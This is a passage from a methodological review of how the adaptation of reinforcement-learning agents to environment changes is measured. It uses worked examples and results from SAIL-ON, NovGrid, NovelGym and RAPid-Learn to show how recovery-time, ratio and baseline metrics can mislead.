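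The recovered level does not reflect how the agent performed while it was recovering, so *NovPhy* also reports the average pass rate over the whole period after the change, which it calls the area under the success curve. This average depends on how long the trial runs. The tested agent would average 0.475 if the trial ended after 300 episodes, 0.605 after 500 and 0.70 after 1,000.

Balloch combines the periods before and after the change in a measure called transfer area under the curve:

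½ × (final score before the change + average score after it)

The second average runs until the agent reaches its final score, which gives (0.90 + 0.475) / 2 = 0.69 for the tested agent. The measure is meant to penalise a method that does well after the change only by doing badly before it, or the reverse. But averaging the two scores hides the fall between them. An agent that went from 0.90 to an average of 0.30 would get 0.60, and so would an agent that scored 0.60 throughout. If the second average does stop at the final score, the measure can also miss differences in recovery speed, since a straight climb from 0.15 to 0.80 averages 0.475 whether it takes 100 episodes or 300.

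### Comparing the agent with somebody else's past

SAIL-ON's evaluators compared each tested agent with a baseline agent, a state-of-the-art system for the normal environment that had no means of handling novelty. Holder and colleagues explain that the tested agent should at least match the baseline before the environment changes. Both will usually do worse just after the change, but the tested agent should then adapt and overtake the baseline. Dividing one score by another removes the units, so evaluators can apply the same formula to image classification and to Monopoly. For instance, the evaluators of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly agent divided its win rate after the change by the baseline's win rate before the change.

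This ratio is called novelty reaction performance. A value of 1 means the agent does as well in the changed environment as a good conventional agent did in the normal one. Sources calculate the ratio in three different ways, which give the tested agent 1.33, 1.01 or 0.50. DARPA SAIL-ON counts only the last 100 instances, when the agent has presumably finished adapting. Holder and colleagues count everything after the change, so their figure, like the area under the success curve, depends on the length of the trial. It would be 0.79 if the trial ended after 300 episodes and 1.17 if it ended after 1,000.

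Measuring every agent against the same baseline prevents a weak agent from looking good simply because it had little performance to lose. An agent that scored 0.20 both before and after the change would keep 100% of its earlier performance, but its novelty reaction performance would be only 0.33.

The drawback of novelty reaction performance is that a strong agent can exceed parity (1.0) without adapting, because the measure divides its score after the change by another agent's score before the change. Suppose the strong agent scores 0.95 before the change and 0.66 after it, and learns nothing in the changed environment. If the other agent scored 0.60 before the change, the strong agent's novelty reaction performance is 0.66 / 0.60 = 1.10.

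| Measure | Tested agent | Strong agent that never adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty reaction performance (last 100 episodes) | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Overall performance task improvement | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Asymptotic performance task improvement (ratio) | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| Recovered level / own score before the change | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Recovered level − frozen score | 0.65 | 0 |

The strong agent scores higher than the tested one on overall performance task improvement, because its steady 0.66 is a higher average than the tested agent's climb from 0.15 to 0.80 followed by 200 episodes at that level. Holder and colleagues report that agents like this appeared in SAIL-ON, with approaches that happened not to depend on the details that had changed. They regard a mixture of resilience and adaptability as a legitimate way to cope with novelty. That is reasonable for someone who only needs the task done,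 but a researcher who wants to know whether an agent can adapt needs the last row of the table, which requires a frozen score.

The from-scratch control also scores well on this measure. It averages 0.775 over its last 100 episodes, which gives it a novelty reaction performance of 1.29, even though it never saw the original environment and so had no earlier performance to recover.

### Changes that make the task easier or harder

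The difference between scores before and after a change also depends on how difficult the new conditions are, not only on how the agent reacts. Pinto and colleagues call a change a "hazard" if the best agents can no longer achieve what the baseline achieved before it, a "bonus" if they can achieve more, and "neutral" if they can achieve about the same. Novelty reaction performance therefore stays below parity after a hazard however well the agent adapts, and it may rise above parity after a bonus even if the agent does nothing differently.

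The two performance task improvement measures compare the agent with a baseline agent on the same tasks after the change. Holder and colleagues say that SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent. The baseline's performance gives at least some indication of how much the change harms an agent that cannot adapt.

Pinto and colleagues tested the idea with two agents, A and B, on 18 changes to Angry Birds. They ran 50 trials for each change, and each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 changed ones. The table gives four of the results as shares, where 0.5 means parity.

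| Agent and type of change | Against the baseline before the change | Against the baseline after the change | Agent's end against its own start after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bonus | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| B, a different bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| B, hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| A, the same hazard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the hazard, B's share of 0.74 means it finished with nearly three times the baseline's score under the same conditions, even though its share of 0.12, or roughly 14% of the baseline's earlier score, looks like a failure. The opposite error appears in the two bonus changes, where Agent A is above parity in the first column but did no better than the baseline on the changed levels. Agent B did considerably better than the baseline, despite being below parity in that column.

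Pinto and colleagues conclude that B adapted to the hazard, but the last column supports this less than the second does. It compares the agent's final ten levels with its first ten after the change, and B's value of 0.50 means that it did not improve between them. They acknowledge when they define the measure that such a value could mean the agent adapted at once or never adjusted. The hazard may have hurt B's usual way of playing less than the baseline's. B's frozen score would have shown whether it adapted.

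Such results also depend on the choice of baseline. Pinto and colleagues found no clear best agent for Angry Birds, so they used the average of three competition entrants as the baseline. In the worked example, a baseline that scored 0.15 after the change instead of 0.30 would double the tested agent's asymptotic performance task improvement from 2.67 to 5.33.

### The agent's own past and the from-scratch control

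The tested agent recovers to a score of 0.80, which is 89% of its own earlier score (0.90) and 94% of the final score of the from-scratch control (0.85). An operator who wants to know whether service is back to normal needs the first percentage. The second is more informative about the agent because it accounts for how well a new agent can do in the changed environment. For example, if the control had reached only 0.50 after a severe barrier and the agent had settled at 0.48, the agent would have regained 53% of its old score but 96% of the control's.

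However, the control's score is only what one learner achieved in a given amount of training. In the example, the control has reached 0.70 after 400 episodes, and the tested agent would be at 114% of the control's level. The control catches up by episode 467, so an experimenter who stopped before then would see only the benefit of the tested agent's earlier experience. Over the full 500 episodes, that experience gives the tested agent a higher average than the control (0.605 against 0.475) but a slightly lower final score.

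Suppose an agent scores 0.90 before the novelty, falls to 0.15 and then recovers to 0.80. Its final score is 89% of the original, but that figure includes the 0.15 it never lost. It regained 0.65 of the 0.75 it lost, or 87%. The two percentages are close here but can be very different. An agent that fell from 0.90 to 0.85 and stayed there would have 94% of its old score but would have regained none of its loss. "Recovered 94%" could describe either calculation, so a report needs to give the scores themselves.

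### Absolute and proportional drops

Suppose one agent's success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and another's falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The first has the larger absolute drop (0.30 against 0.20), but the second has the larger proportional drop (50% against 33%). If all failures are equally bad, the absolute drop is the relevant measure, because the change causes 30 additional failures per 100 attempts for the first agent and 20 for the second. The proportional drop is more useful for seeing how much of each agent's skill remains.

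To compare how much skill each agent keeps, it makes sense to subtract the random agent's score first, since it reflects no skill. With a random score of 0.10, the first agent keeps 0.50 of its original 0.80 above random, or about 63%, and the second keeps 0.10 of its 0.30, or 33%. Subtracting the random score widens the gap between the agents because half of the second agent's remaining score was achievable by chance.

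### Floors and ceilings

Balloch and colleagues note that barrier changes may push agents down to the minimum possible score. If several agents fall to zero, this floor effect makes each agent's drop equal to its starting score, so an agent that started at 0.40 will seem less affected than one that started at 0.90. The scores also don't show how close each agent came to succeeding. If the experimenter counts only completed tasks, an agent that fails at the first step and one that fails at the last both score zero.

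In one of the changes Goel and colleagues tested, the crafting table was on fire and the agent had to fetch water before it could craft anything. The success rates of all four agents fell from 1.0 to 0, but their average times to adapt ranged from 127,200 to 372,960 steps. Goel and colleagues infer from the sharp fall that the fire was harder to adapt to than the other changes. However, the agent that adapted to the fire in 127,200 steps needed 701,760 when fences surrounded the trees, and its success rate had fallen to 0 then too. A score that gave credit for each completed stage of the task might have distinguished these drops.

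A success rate that is already at its maximum also cannot show whether agents have begun to use a shortcut. In another of Goel and colleagues' changes, a chest appeared that contained every ingredient the agent needed, but the agents already succeeded every time. For such cases, Goel and colleagues define post-adaptation efficiency as the average time to solve the task before the change minus the average time after adaptation. A positive value means the agent has become faster.

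In their results, however, Goel and colleagues mark lower values as better. They report values from about 61 to 169 for changes that add work, such as the fences, and about −3 for the chest. Extra obstacles are unlikely to save agents so much time, so they probably subtracted in the opposite order, which would mean the chest saved about three steps. As with resilience, a reader has to check the direction of the measure before comparing agents.

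### Ratios with small denominators

A floor also causes trouble when the floor score is the denominator of a ratio. DARPA SAIL-ON calculates each ratio separately for every trial, then averages them, so one trial with a very low baseline score can dominate the average. Suppose the tested agent finishes at 0.80 in all ten trials, while the baseline finishes at 0.30 in nine of them and at 0.01 in the tenth. The ratio is 2.67 in nine trials and 80 in the tenth, which averages to 10.4. If the evaluators averaged each agent's scores first and then divided, they would get 2.95.

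Chance variation in the baseline's score before the change has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the baseline's true success rate before the change is 0.60, but it wins three of its ten games in one trial and nine of ten in another. If the recovered level is 0.80 in both trials, novelty reaction performance is 2.67 in the first and 0.89 in the second. The average is 1.78, above the 1.33 that the baseline's true success rate would give. This upward bias is likely to be greater when the period before the change is shorter.

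Averaging ratios can also make one of two evenly matched agents look better. If the tested agent scores 0.80 and the baseline 0.40 in one trial, and they swap scores in the next, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, so the tested agent appears to be ahead. The tested agent's shares of the combined score are 0.67 and 0.33, which average 0.5.

Shares therefore behave better than plain ratios, and they cannot exceed 1 as long as no score is negative. But they saturate when the baseline scores zero, so an agent that scores 0.01 and one that scores 0.80 both get a share of 1. If both agents score zero, the formula divides zero by zero. Pinto and colleagues avoid this by setting the share to 0 whenever the tested agent's final score is zero, but a tie at zero then looks like a loss for the tested agent.

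Neither form works with negative scores. In one of the NovGrid mazes that Balloch describes, stepping into lava earns a reward of −1, so an average score can easily fall below zero. If the tested agent averaged −0.20 and the baseline 0.10, the tested agent's share of their combined score would be −0.20 / −0.10 = 2, four times the parity value of 0.5, even though it did worse. Subtracting the baseline's score from the tested agent's would give −0.30, which correctly ranks the tested agent lower.

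## How long recovery takes

The same learning curve gives very different recovery times depending on what counts as recovery. In the worked example, the tested agent's performance falls from 0.90 to 0.15, then climbs in a straight line and settles at 0.80 after 300 episodes. The from-scratch control ends at 0.85.

| Criterion for recovery | Score required | Episodes after the change |
|---|---|---|
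| Fixed target of 0.50 | 0.50 | 162 |
| 80% of the old score | 0.72 | 263 |
| 95% of the agent's own final score | 0.76 | 282 |
| Convergence (the curve stops rising) | 0.80 | 300 |
| 95% of the control's final score | 0.81 | Never |
| 90% of the old score | 0.81 | Never |

### What counts as recovery

An operator who wants normal service back would require the agent to regain some share of its old score. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug and colleagues, 2022), which studies programs that learn from a continuous flow of data, requires all of it. Its "drift restoration time" ends at the first step at which performance has returned to its average from before the change. By this measure, the tested agent would never recover, and no agent would recover from a severe barrier. An agent that ignored a harmless shortcut would have a recovery time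 of zero.

Balloch instead counts the steps until an agent reaches 95% of maximum performance in the changed environment. If the maximum is the agent's own, the agent can always meet this criterion, but the measure favours agents that stop improving at a low score. Suppose an agent climbs from 0.15 to 0.30 in 50 episodes and then stops improving. It reaches 95% of its final score after 45 episodes, so it appears to recover six times as fast as the tested agent, although it still fails 70% of the time.

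Recovery time can also mislead when a change opens a shortcut. In one of Balloch's tests, lava that used to end the episode became safe to cross, which created a shorter route. The test compared eleven agents that differed in how they explored. Six had exactly the same average recovery time, about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. They probably met the criterion at the first measurement, because the old route already earned at least 95% of the maximum. Two of these six, ICM and GIRL, did not consistently find the shortcut, while DIAYN, which did well on this change, had a recovery time of 58,000 steps.

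Measuring recovery by convergence instead of a percentage still requires a rule for deciding when the agent has converged. Balloch and colleagues define recovery time in NovGrid as the number of interactions before the agent converges, but they give no such rule. Their example agent, trained with the standard algorithm PPO, "only converges around 300k timesteps" after the key swap, at a score of about 0.8. Another reader of the same jagged curve might choose a different point.

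Goel and colleagues do state a rule for NovelGym. They evaluate the agent after every "epoch" of 4,800 steps, and it has converged when it meets three conditions:

- its success rate is at least 0.9 in the last five epochs;
- its average reward in those epochs is at least 400;
- its best success rate and reward over the last ten epochs are no higher than its best over the last five.

The third condition rules out an agent that has recently got worse, but an agent that is still improving can satisfy it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that some agents might have reached perfect scores with more training. In practice, their rule works like a fixed target of 0.9 that the agent must hold for five evaluations. The tested agent in the worked example would never converge by this rule, even though its curve is flat from episode 300. If the count runs until the agent has met all the conditions, the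 rule also adds at least 19,200 steps, which is the gap between the first good evaluation and the fifth.

A fixed target is useful when the task sets a standard, such as a minimum success rate for safe operation. It also requires the same performance from every agent. However, if one agent improves quickly at first and another reaches a higher level, the choice of target can change their ranking.

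Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, measure recovery against what the same learner can achieve under the new conditions. They run the learner on three streams: one with only the old conditions, one with only the new ones, and one that moves from the old to the new. In a mushroom-classification task, for example, they built the new stream by swapping the labels "edible" and "poisonous". Recovery begins when performance on the mixed stream falls below 95% of performance on the old stream and ends when it reaches 95% of performance on the new stream.

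The new-only learner is a from-scratch control that trains from the beginning of the experiment, so its performance has normally levelled off by the time the mixed stream changes. If the control in the worked example had also trained from the beginning, the tested agent would need to reach 95% of 0.85, or 0.8075, and would never recover. If the control started at the injection point instead, the tested agent's recovery time would be zero, because its 0.15 would already exceed 95% of the control's 0.10.

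### Runs that never recover

When a run ends before the agent meets the criterion, the experimenter knows only that recovery would have taken longer than the test. Statisticians call this a censored observation. If such runs are left out, the average covers only successful runs, as it does when undetected trials are left out of SAIL-ON's M1.

Balloch's results for the opposite lava change, in which safe lava became deadly, show how much this can matter. RE3, an agent with a bonus for visiting varied states, had the shortest average recovery time, at 896,000 steps. NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to its network, was second, at 963,000. Balloch states that these averages include only runs that converged. The share of runs that converged after learning the original task was 20% for RE3 and 80% for NoisyNets, according to an appendix.

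One remedy is a capped mean, which counts every unrecovered run as if it had recovered at the end of the test. If each run had ended 10 million steps after the change, the capped means would be:

- RE3: 0.2 × 0.896 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 million steps
- NoisyNets: 0.8 × 0.963 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 million steps

The agent that looked slightly faster now appears to take almost three times as long to recover. A capped mean understates the time that unrecovered runs would have needed. It also depends on the cap, so it can only be interpreted if the length of the test is known.

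A survival curve plots the share of runs that have not yet recovered against the experience since the change, so it can include runs that never recover without inventing values for them. RE3's curve would level off at 80% and NoisyNets' at 20%. The median recovery time is the point at which the curve crosses 50%. NoisyNets' curve crosses it during the test, but RE3's does not, so RE3's median is longer than the test. If some runs stopped early, for example because a computer failed, the standard Kaplan-Meier method can still use them. At each recovery, it calculates the share of runs still under observation that recovered at that point, so a run that stopped early counts until it stopped.

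When a recovery time is censored, the learning curve can help show whether the agent needed more time or had stopped improving, because a run that is still climbing at the end differs from one that has been flat for thousands of episodes. Shaker and Hüllermeier advise against ending a stream while the learner is still recovering, because nobody can then tell whether it would have recovered fully. In their experiment with 683 breast-cancer records, two tree-based learners never recovered, which they attribute to the short stream. One of the two, AdpHoef, recovered well on 8,124 mushroom records but failed to recover on 20,000 records of letters in 20 fonts, which it had to sort into 26 classes, so the amount of data a learner needs also depends on the problem.

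### Counting what the agent loses

Lost area doesn't require a recovery criterion. It is the total gap between the old score and the current one over all episodes after the change. The tested agent averages 0.605 over 500 episodes, so its lost area is (0.90 − 0.605) × 500 = 147.5 score units. If the score is a success rate, the change has caused about 147.5 additional failures.

This number is useful to anyone who bears the consequences of the failures, but it combines the depth of the drop, the speed of recovery and any permanent loss. An agent that fell to 0.605 and never improved would also lose 147.5 units. So would one that failed 164 episodes in a row and then immediately returned to 0.90.

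Splitting the area at the recovered level of 0.80 separates some of these effects. The tested agent temporarily loses (0.80 − 0.475) × 300 = 97.5 units while it climbs to that level, and this figure would be the same however long the test ran. The remaining 50 units are a permanent loss, from the 0.10 gap between the old score and the recovered level over 500 episodes. That loss would double to 100 after 1,000 episodes.

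### Is it faster than starting again?

A recovery time of 300 episodes is only impressive if a new agent would need longer. The from-scratch control provides the comparison.

| Score to reach | Tested agent | From-scratch control | Episodes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 162 | 267 | 105 |
| 0.72 | 263 | 413 | 150 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 467 | 167 |
| 0.85 | Never | 500 | None |

Earlier experience lets the tested agent reach 0.80 in 167 fewer episodes than the control, but the control's final score is higher. After 500 episodes, the tested agent has accumulated 65 more score units than the control. From then on, the control scores 0.05 more per episode, so it needs another 1,300 episodes to catch up. Starting again would give a higher total score only if the environment stayed the same for more than 1,800 episodes.

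Recovery times compare the agents' speed only if both agents have to reach the same score. If each only had to reach 95% of its own final score, the times would be 282 and 472 episodes, but the control's target would be 0.81 and the tested agent's would be 0.76.

Researchers in DARPA's programme on lifelong learning, in which agents learn a series of tasks, made similar comparisons with a "single-task expert" trained on one task alone. *L2Explorer* (2022), a test environment that uses the programme's metrics, measures sample efficiency as the experience an agent needs to reach its maximum performance, relative to the expert. The programme's relative performance metric compares the two learning curves as a whole. According to *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022), a value above 1 can mean faster learning, a higher final level or both. If the comparison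 is a ratio of the areas under the curves, the tested agent would get 0.605 / 0.475 = 1.27 over 500 episodes, which would not show that its final score was lower.

Balloch's two lava tests can serve as controls for each other. In one, agents first learned a maze with deadly lava. In the other, they first learned the maze with safe lava, which then became deadly. The time new agents took to learn the deadly maze in the first test can therefore serve as a baseline for the time agents took to adapt to it in the second. Balloch does not make this comparison, but readers can make it from the published averages.

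| Agent | Learning the deadly maze from scratch (million steps) | Recovering after safe lava became deadly (million steps) | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.70 | 2.56 | 60% |
| NoisyNets | 1.31 | 0.96 | 80% |
| RE3 | 1.86 | 0.90 | 20% |
| RIDE | 0.73 | 4.51 | 60% |

Eight of the eleven agents took longer to recover than to learn the maze from scratch, and RIDE took six times as long on average. For two of the eight the difference was small, the times varied a lot between runs, and both columns leave out runs that failed to converge. Balloch suggests that adapting to a difficult barrier can resemble learning a separate task with no prior knowledge. These figures suggest it can be slower than that, perhaps because an agent that has learned to walk straight across the lava explores too little to find another way round.

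The original learning time in the same test would have been a poor control. PPO learned the maze with safe lava in only about 71,000 steps because the lava was easy to cross, so any recovery from the barrier would look extremely slow by comparison.

### Steps, episodes and computing time

Recovery times also depend on the unit of measurement. Goel and colleagues allow time steps, actions or processor time, and Balloch distinguishes interactions with the environment from training iterations. Tests built around games or puzzles often count completed tasks.

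Agents can rank in opposite orders when recovery time is measured in steps rather than episodes, because episodes vary in length. Suppose agent A keeps walking into lava and dying early, so its episodes average 20 steps, and it recovers after 300 of them. Agent B recovers after 100 episodes but wanders until the 400-step time limit in each. A needs three times as many episodes as B but only 6,000 steps, compared with B's 40,000.

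Counting only interactions favours agents that do more computing between them. One agent may update its network once per step and another ten times, by replaying stored experience. An agent with a model of the environment can also practise in that model, as one of Balloch's does, without adding to its count of real steps. Counting only interactions is reasonable for a robot, because every real attempt takes time and risks damage. If the environment is a fast simulation, processor time may be the main constraint. The number of gradient updates measures processor time only roughly, because updating a large network takes more computing than updating a small one.

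Shaker and Hüllermeier divide the length of the recovery by the length of the whole stream. A recovery that takes 1,000 records therefore has a value of 0.1 in a stream of 10,000 and 0.05 in a stream of 20,000, although the learner recovers equally fast in both. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) describes the same measure without the division, so a reader has to check which version a result uses.

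Recovery times also need a stated starting point. The tested agent converges 300 episodes after the injection, or 289 episodes after its 11-episode detection delay ends. Counting from the injection includes slow detection in the recovery time, which is reasonable for an operator but makes learning speeds harder to compare.

### Noise, smoothing and too few runs

Real scores fluctuate, so an agent may meet a recovery criterion by luck. Suppose the worked example's scores are success rates, averaged over separate blocks of ten episodes. The agent's true success rate reaches 0.72 after 263 episodes, but in about half of all runs, at least one block will have reached that mark by episode 210, with eight or more successes. A definition that uses the first time the average meets the criterion, such as Haug and colleagues' restoration time, therefore tends to give times that are too short when the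 averages are noisy. Requiring the agent to stay above the mark for several evaluations reduces this problem but lengthens the measured time.

Averaging over more episodes delays the measured recovery. If each point on the curve is the mean of the last 100 episodes, the tested agent appears to reach 0.72 after 314 episodes instead of 263, and 0.80 after 400 instead of 300. The average also mixes scores from before and after the injection, so it stays above 0.72 for the first 24 episodes after the injection. A program that looked for the first point above 0.72 would therefore report an instant recovery. The lowest point on the smoothed curve would be 0.26 instead of 0.15. Starting a new average at the injection point avoids the last two errors but not the delay.

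Infrequent evaluation also increases measured recovery times, because an agent that meets the criterion between two evaluations isn't recorded as recovered until the next one. Evaluating every 4,800 steps, as in NovelGym, adds about 2,400 steps on average. That is minor for a recovery that takes 700,000 steps but would matter for one that takes 10,000.

Using too few runs is often a greater source of error. Experimenters repeat each test with different random seeds, which set the agent's initial network and the chance events in the run. Goel and colleagues tested one change that let the agent trade only from one cell away. Over ten seeds, a transfer-learning agent took an average of 350,880 steps to adapt (standard deviation 237,039), compared with 227,040 when it had a curiosity bonus (standard deviation 112,120). The bonus seems to save about 124,000 steps, but the standard error of that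 difference is about 83,000. If the bonus had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about one comparison in six.

Balloch used ten seeds in the grid worlds and five in a simulated walking task, and reports interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals. An interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so one very slow run cannot dominate it. An experimenter could count unrecovered runs as the slowest results and still calculate this mean, as long as they made up no more than a quarter of the total. Balloch leaves them out of the recovery-time plots, so the intervals describe only the agents that recovered.

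Averaging the learning curves before measuring recovery can give a different recovery time from measuring each run and averaging the times. Suppose ten agents each go from constant failure to constant success in a single episode, the first after 50 episodes, the next after 100, and so on up to 500. Their average recovery time is 275 episodes, but the average of their curves climbs in steps and does not reach 95% success until episode 500. The averaged curve looks like gradual learning, though each agent improved all at once. Shaker and Hüllermeier recommend averaging curves over many random orderings of the data to make them smoother, which suits learners that improve steadily. For agents that recover suddenly, the individual times are more informative.

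## Controlled experiments in gridworlds, crafting worlds and physics games

Most of the measures described so far come from experiments with the same basic design. The main examples date from 2022 to 2024 and use planners and small neural networks built for a single game as agents, so the scores reflect the methods of that period rather than today's systems.

### The standard design

The protocol that Goel and colleagues set out for NovelGym is typical, and has four phases:

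1. The agent trains in the original environment until its score stops rising.
2. The experimenter injects the change and measures the agent's score before it learns anything new.
3. The agent goes on learning in the changed environment until it meets a convergence rule or runs out of time.
4. The experimenter tests the adapted agent.

The later phases depend on the score levelling off in the first. If it were still climbing when the rule changed, experimenters couldn't tell how much of any later movement came from the change and how much from ordinary learning. When a curve has been flat for a long time and drops at the moment a rule changes, the change is the only plausible cause. Experimenters then repeat the run with different random seeds and compare the curves of several agents that faced the same change.

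NovGrid, by Balloch and colleagues, introduces novelty automatically. It uses a wrapper, a layer of code around an existing grid world, that counts episodes and builds every new grid under altered rules from a chosen episode onwards. The agent's own code stays the same, and the agent is not told about the change. Because the wrapper acts when the grid resets, the change always comes between episodes.

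### One agent and one swapped key

To demonstrate NovGrid, Balloch and colleagues ran the key swap on a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door. A PPO agent trained for 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, before the working key changed, and for another 500,000 steps afterwards. It kept learning from reward, with no special means of adapting.

A random agent never earned any reward on this task, so the PPO agent's resilience of 0.0531 equals the score of its frozen, pre-swap policy, which had become almost useless. After learning from one episode, the agent scored 0.22. It converged about 300,000 steps after the swap, or roughly 1,200 episodes at the average pre-swap length, at about 0.8, which was below its score before the swap.

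A competent agent can lose nearly all its reward when a single rule changes, and ordinary learning can take hundreds of thousands of steps to recover it. A test of one baseline and one change can't show how typical this is. Balloch and colleagues do not state how many runs the curve represents, so readers can't judge how much the figures would vary. The one-shot score is the most doubtful figure. Balloch and colleagues take 0.22 as a sign of promise, but a rise from 0.05 after one episode could easily be luck, given how long the rest of the recovery took.

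Balloch and colleagues also report no control agent trained from scratch on the new environment. The original agent's first 500,000 steps could have served as that control, since swapping the keys leaves the task equally hard, but they do not report when it first converged.

Balloch and colleagues describe the PPO result as a lower bound for future agents to beat, but agents with added components can do worse. In the lava test described earlier, RIDE took longer to recover than PPO alone.

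### More agents and more kinds of change

Balloch's dissertation extended the work to eleven exploration methods and five environment changes, some in grid worlds and some in simulated robot control. The swap of keys came after 5 million steps. Two other changes, making lava safe and lengthening a walking robot's thigh, came after 10 million.

Balloch concludes that, across all types of change, methods adapted best if they sought varied experience or added randomness to avoid overfitting. NoisyNets, which relies on randomness, did well after the key swap. After the thigh change, NoisyNets and DIAYN, which practises a range of skills, had the highest scores and adapted fastest. Agents that had walked well with the short thigh also tended to walk well with the long one, but scores before and after the key swap showed no such link, so a good score before a change doesn't reliably predict a good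 recovery.

These comparisons depended on the type of change. When safe lava opened a shortcut, methods that depend heavily on randomness lost some of their advantage, while varied experience helped more. After barrier changes, the methods barely differed, which might mean that none of them helps much with a barrier. However, the average recovery times for some methods, such as RE3, come from very few runs.

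In a separate experiment, Balloch tested DOPS, which trains an agent's world model and its policy on different selections of past experience. A simulated walker's thigh grew from 0.175 to 0.3 metres in one test and shrank from 0.3 to 0.175 metres in the other, with five runs of each method. Balloch reports that DOPS adapted with less experience than the alternatives and kept its performance stable. As with the two lava changes, each test can serve as a control for the other.

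A third set of experiments compared WorldCloner, Balloch's own system, with PPO and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural model of its world and trains its policy inside that model. WorldCloner stores its model as explicit rules, such as the conditions under which a key opens a door. When an observation contradicts a rule, WorldCloner splits that rule, adds a new one and leaves the others unchanged. It then trains its policy in the corrected model.

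| Change | Order of recovery |
|---|---|
| Key swap (delta) | DreamerV2, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Deadly lava becomes safe (shortcut) | WorldCloner, then PPO; DreamerV2 never found the shortcut |
| Safe lava becomes deadly (barrier) | WorldCloner and DreamerV2 together; PPO never regained the maximum score |

WorldCloner beat PPO on all three changes but beat DreamerV2 on only one, although Balloch presents it as a dramatic improvement on conventional neural methods. The results are averages over three runs. In the table, DreamerV2 ranks first on the key swap and last on the shortcut, so testing only one change risks a misleading ranking.

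### Repairing one step of a plan

In a crafting world, an agent has to complete a long chain of steps, and a change may break only one of them. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) tested agents that try to repair the broken step and keep the rest. The task is to craft a pogo stick on a 12-by-12 grid inspired by Minecraft. The agent breaks trees into logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, makes a tree tap at a crafting table, uses the tap to collect rubber from a tree and combines the materials.

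RAPid-Learn begins with a planner, a program that works out a sequence of steps from a written description of the world's rules. After each step, the agent checks whether the expected effect has occurred. If it hasn't, the agent trains a small reinforcement learner to reach a state from which the plan can continue. The learner earns 1,000 points for reaching such a state, loses 350 if it makes the task impossible (by wasting materials, for example) and loses one for every other step. The agent then reuses the learned solution whenever that step fails.

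Goel and colleagues compared three versions. The unguided version explores at random. The other two favour actions that are new or have just failed, and sometimes begin by walking to an unfamiliar object. Among these actions, the "UCB" version most strongly prefers those it has tried least, while the "uniform" version raises the probability of all of them equally. The two baselines had learned the whole task by reinforcement learning and continued training after the change. Actor-critic transfer used PPO, and policy reuse used a simpler algorithm.

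The five tests were as follows:

- **Rubber tree:** ordinary trees stop giving rubber, and the agent has to place its tap in front of a new kind of tree.
- **Axe and fire:** trees break only if the agent holds an axe, and the crafting table is on fire. The agent already has the axe and some water.
- **Axe:** the same rule for trees, but the agent has to find the axe.
- **Fire:** the table is on fire, and the agent has to find the water.
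- **Scraping:** breaking trees has no effect, but a new action scrapes planks from them.

The table gives the average number of steps each agent took to adapt, with its final success rate in brackets.

| Change | UCB | Uniform | Unguided | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber tree | 28,500 (0.95) | 32,800 (0.93) | 37,300 (0.91) | Did not converge | Did not converge |
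| Axe and fire | 4,020 (0.97) | 4,560 (0.97) | 6,930 (0.98) | 176,000 (0.93) | 808,000 (0.92) |
| Axe | 2,350 (0.95) | 1,300 (0.85) | 1,490 (0.84) | 98,000 (0.90) | 557,000 (0.92) |
| Fire | 8,610 (0.98) | 4,400 (0.99) | 5,120 (0.98) | 167,000 (0.90) | 790,000 (0.94) |
| Scraping | 6,820 (0.86) | 2,010 (0.87) | 1,720 (0.96) | 68,600 (0.93) | 193,000 (0.94) |

On the four changes that every agent adapted to, actor-critic transfer needed 38 to 75 times as many steps as the fastest planning agent, a gap too large to be chance. The success rates were less one-sided. After the axe change, the two fastest planning agents succeeded less often than either baseline, so they would rank last if judged by the level of performance they recovered.

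The evidence for guided exploration is much weaker than the evidence for planning. The UCB version was slower than the unguided one on three of the five changes. It was 8,800 steps faster on the rubber tree, where Goel and colleagues emphasise its benefit, but that difference is smaller than its standard error of about 9,500 steps.

The planning agents also started with a full description of the original rules, which Goel and colleagues acknowledge heavily biases the comparison in the planners' favour. The researchers tried to compensate by giving the baselines extra rewards for intermediate steps during the original training. Even so, the planning agents had to learn only the missing step, while the baselines had to adjust a policy for the whole task. The guided versions also had information about which objects and actions were new, a strong hint about where to look. The results are good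 evidence that an agent recovers faster when it can keep the intact parts of its knowledge, but they don't show that it could acquire that knowledge in reusable form by itself.

### The same idea in NovelGym

Two years later, Goel's group repeated the comparison in NovelGym, using a longer version of the pogo-stick task that also involves mining and trading. Two of the four agents combined RAPid-Learn's planner with PPO, and one of these also had a curiosity bonus for reaching states it could not predict. The other two were transfer agents, one with the same bonus, trained on the original task for 4 million steps. All four succeeded every time before the change. The table shows average steps to adapt over ten seeds, with final success rates in brackets.

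| Change | Planner | Planner with curiosity | Transfer | Transfer with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 68,160 (1.00) | 71,040 (1.00) | 114,240 (0.97) | 169,440 (0.97) |
| Chest holds every ingredient | Not tested | Not tested | 24,000 (0.98) | 24,000 (1.00) |
| Trading works only from one cell away | 96,480 (0.96) | 102,720 (0.95) | 350,880 (0.96) | 227,040 (0.99) |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,400 (0.95) | 69,120 (0.96) | 701,760 (0.92) | 854,400 (0.93) |
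| Crafting table on fire | 252,000 (0.95) | 263,520 (0.95) | 127,200 (0.96) | 372,960 (0.94) |

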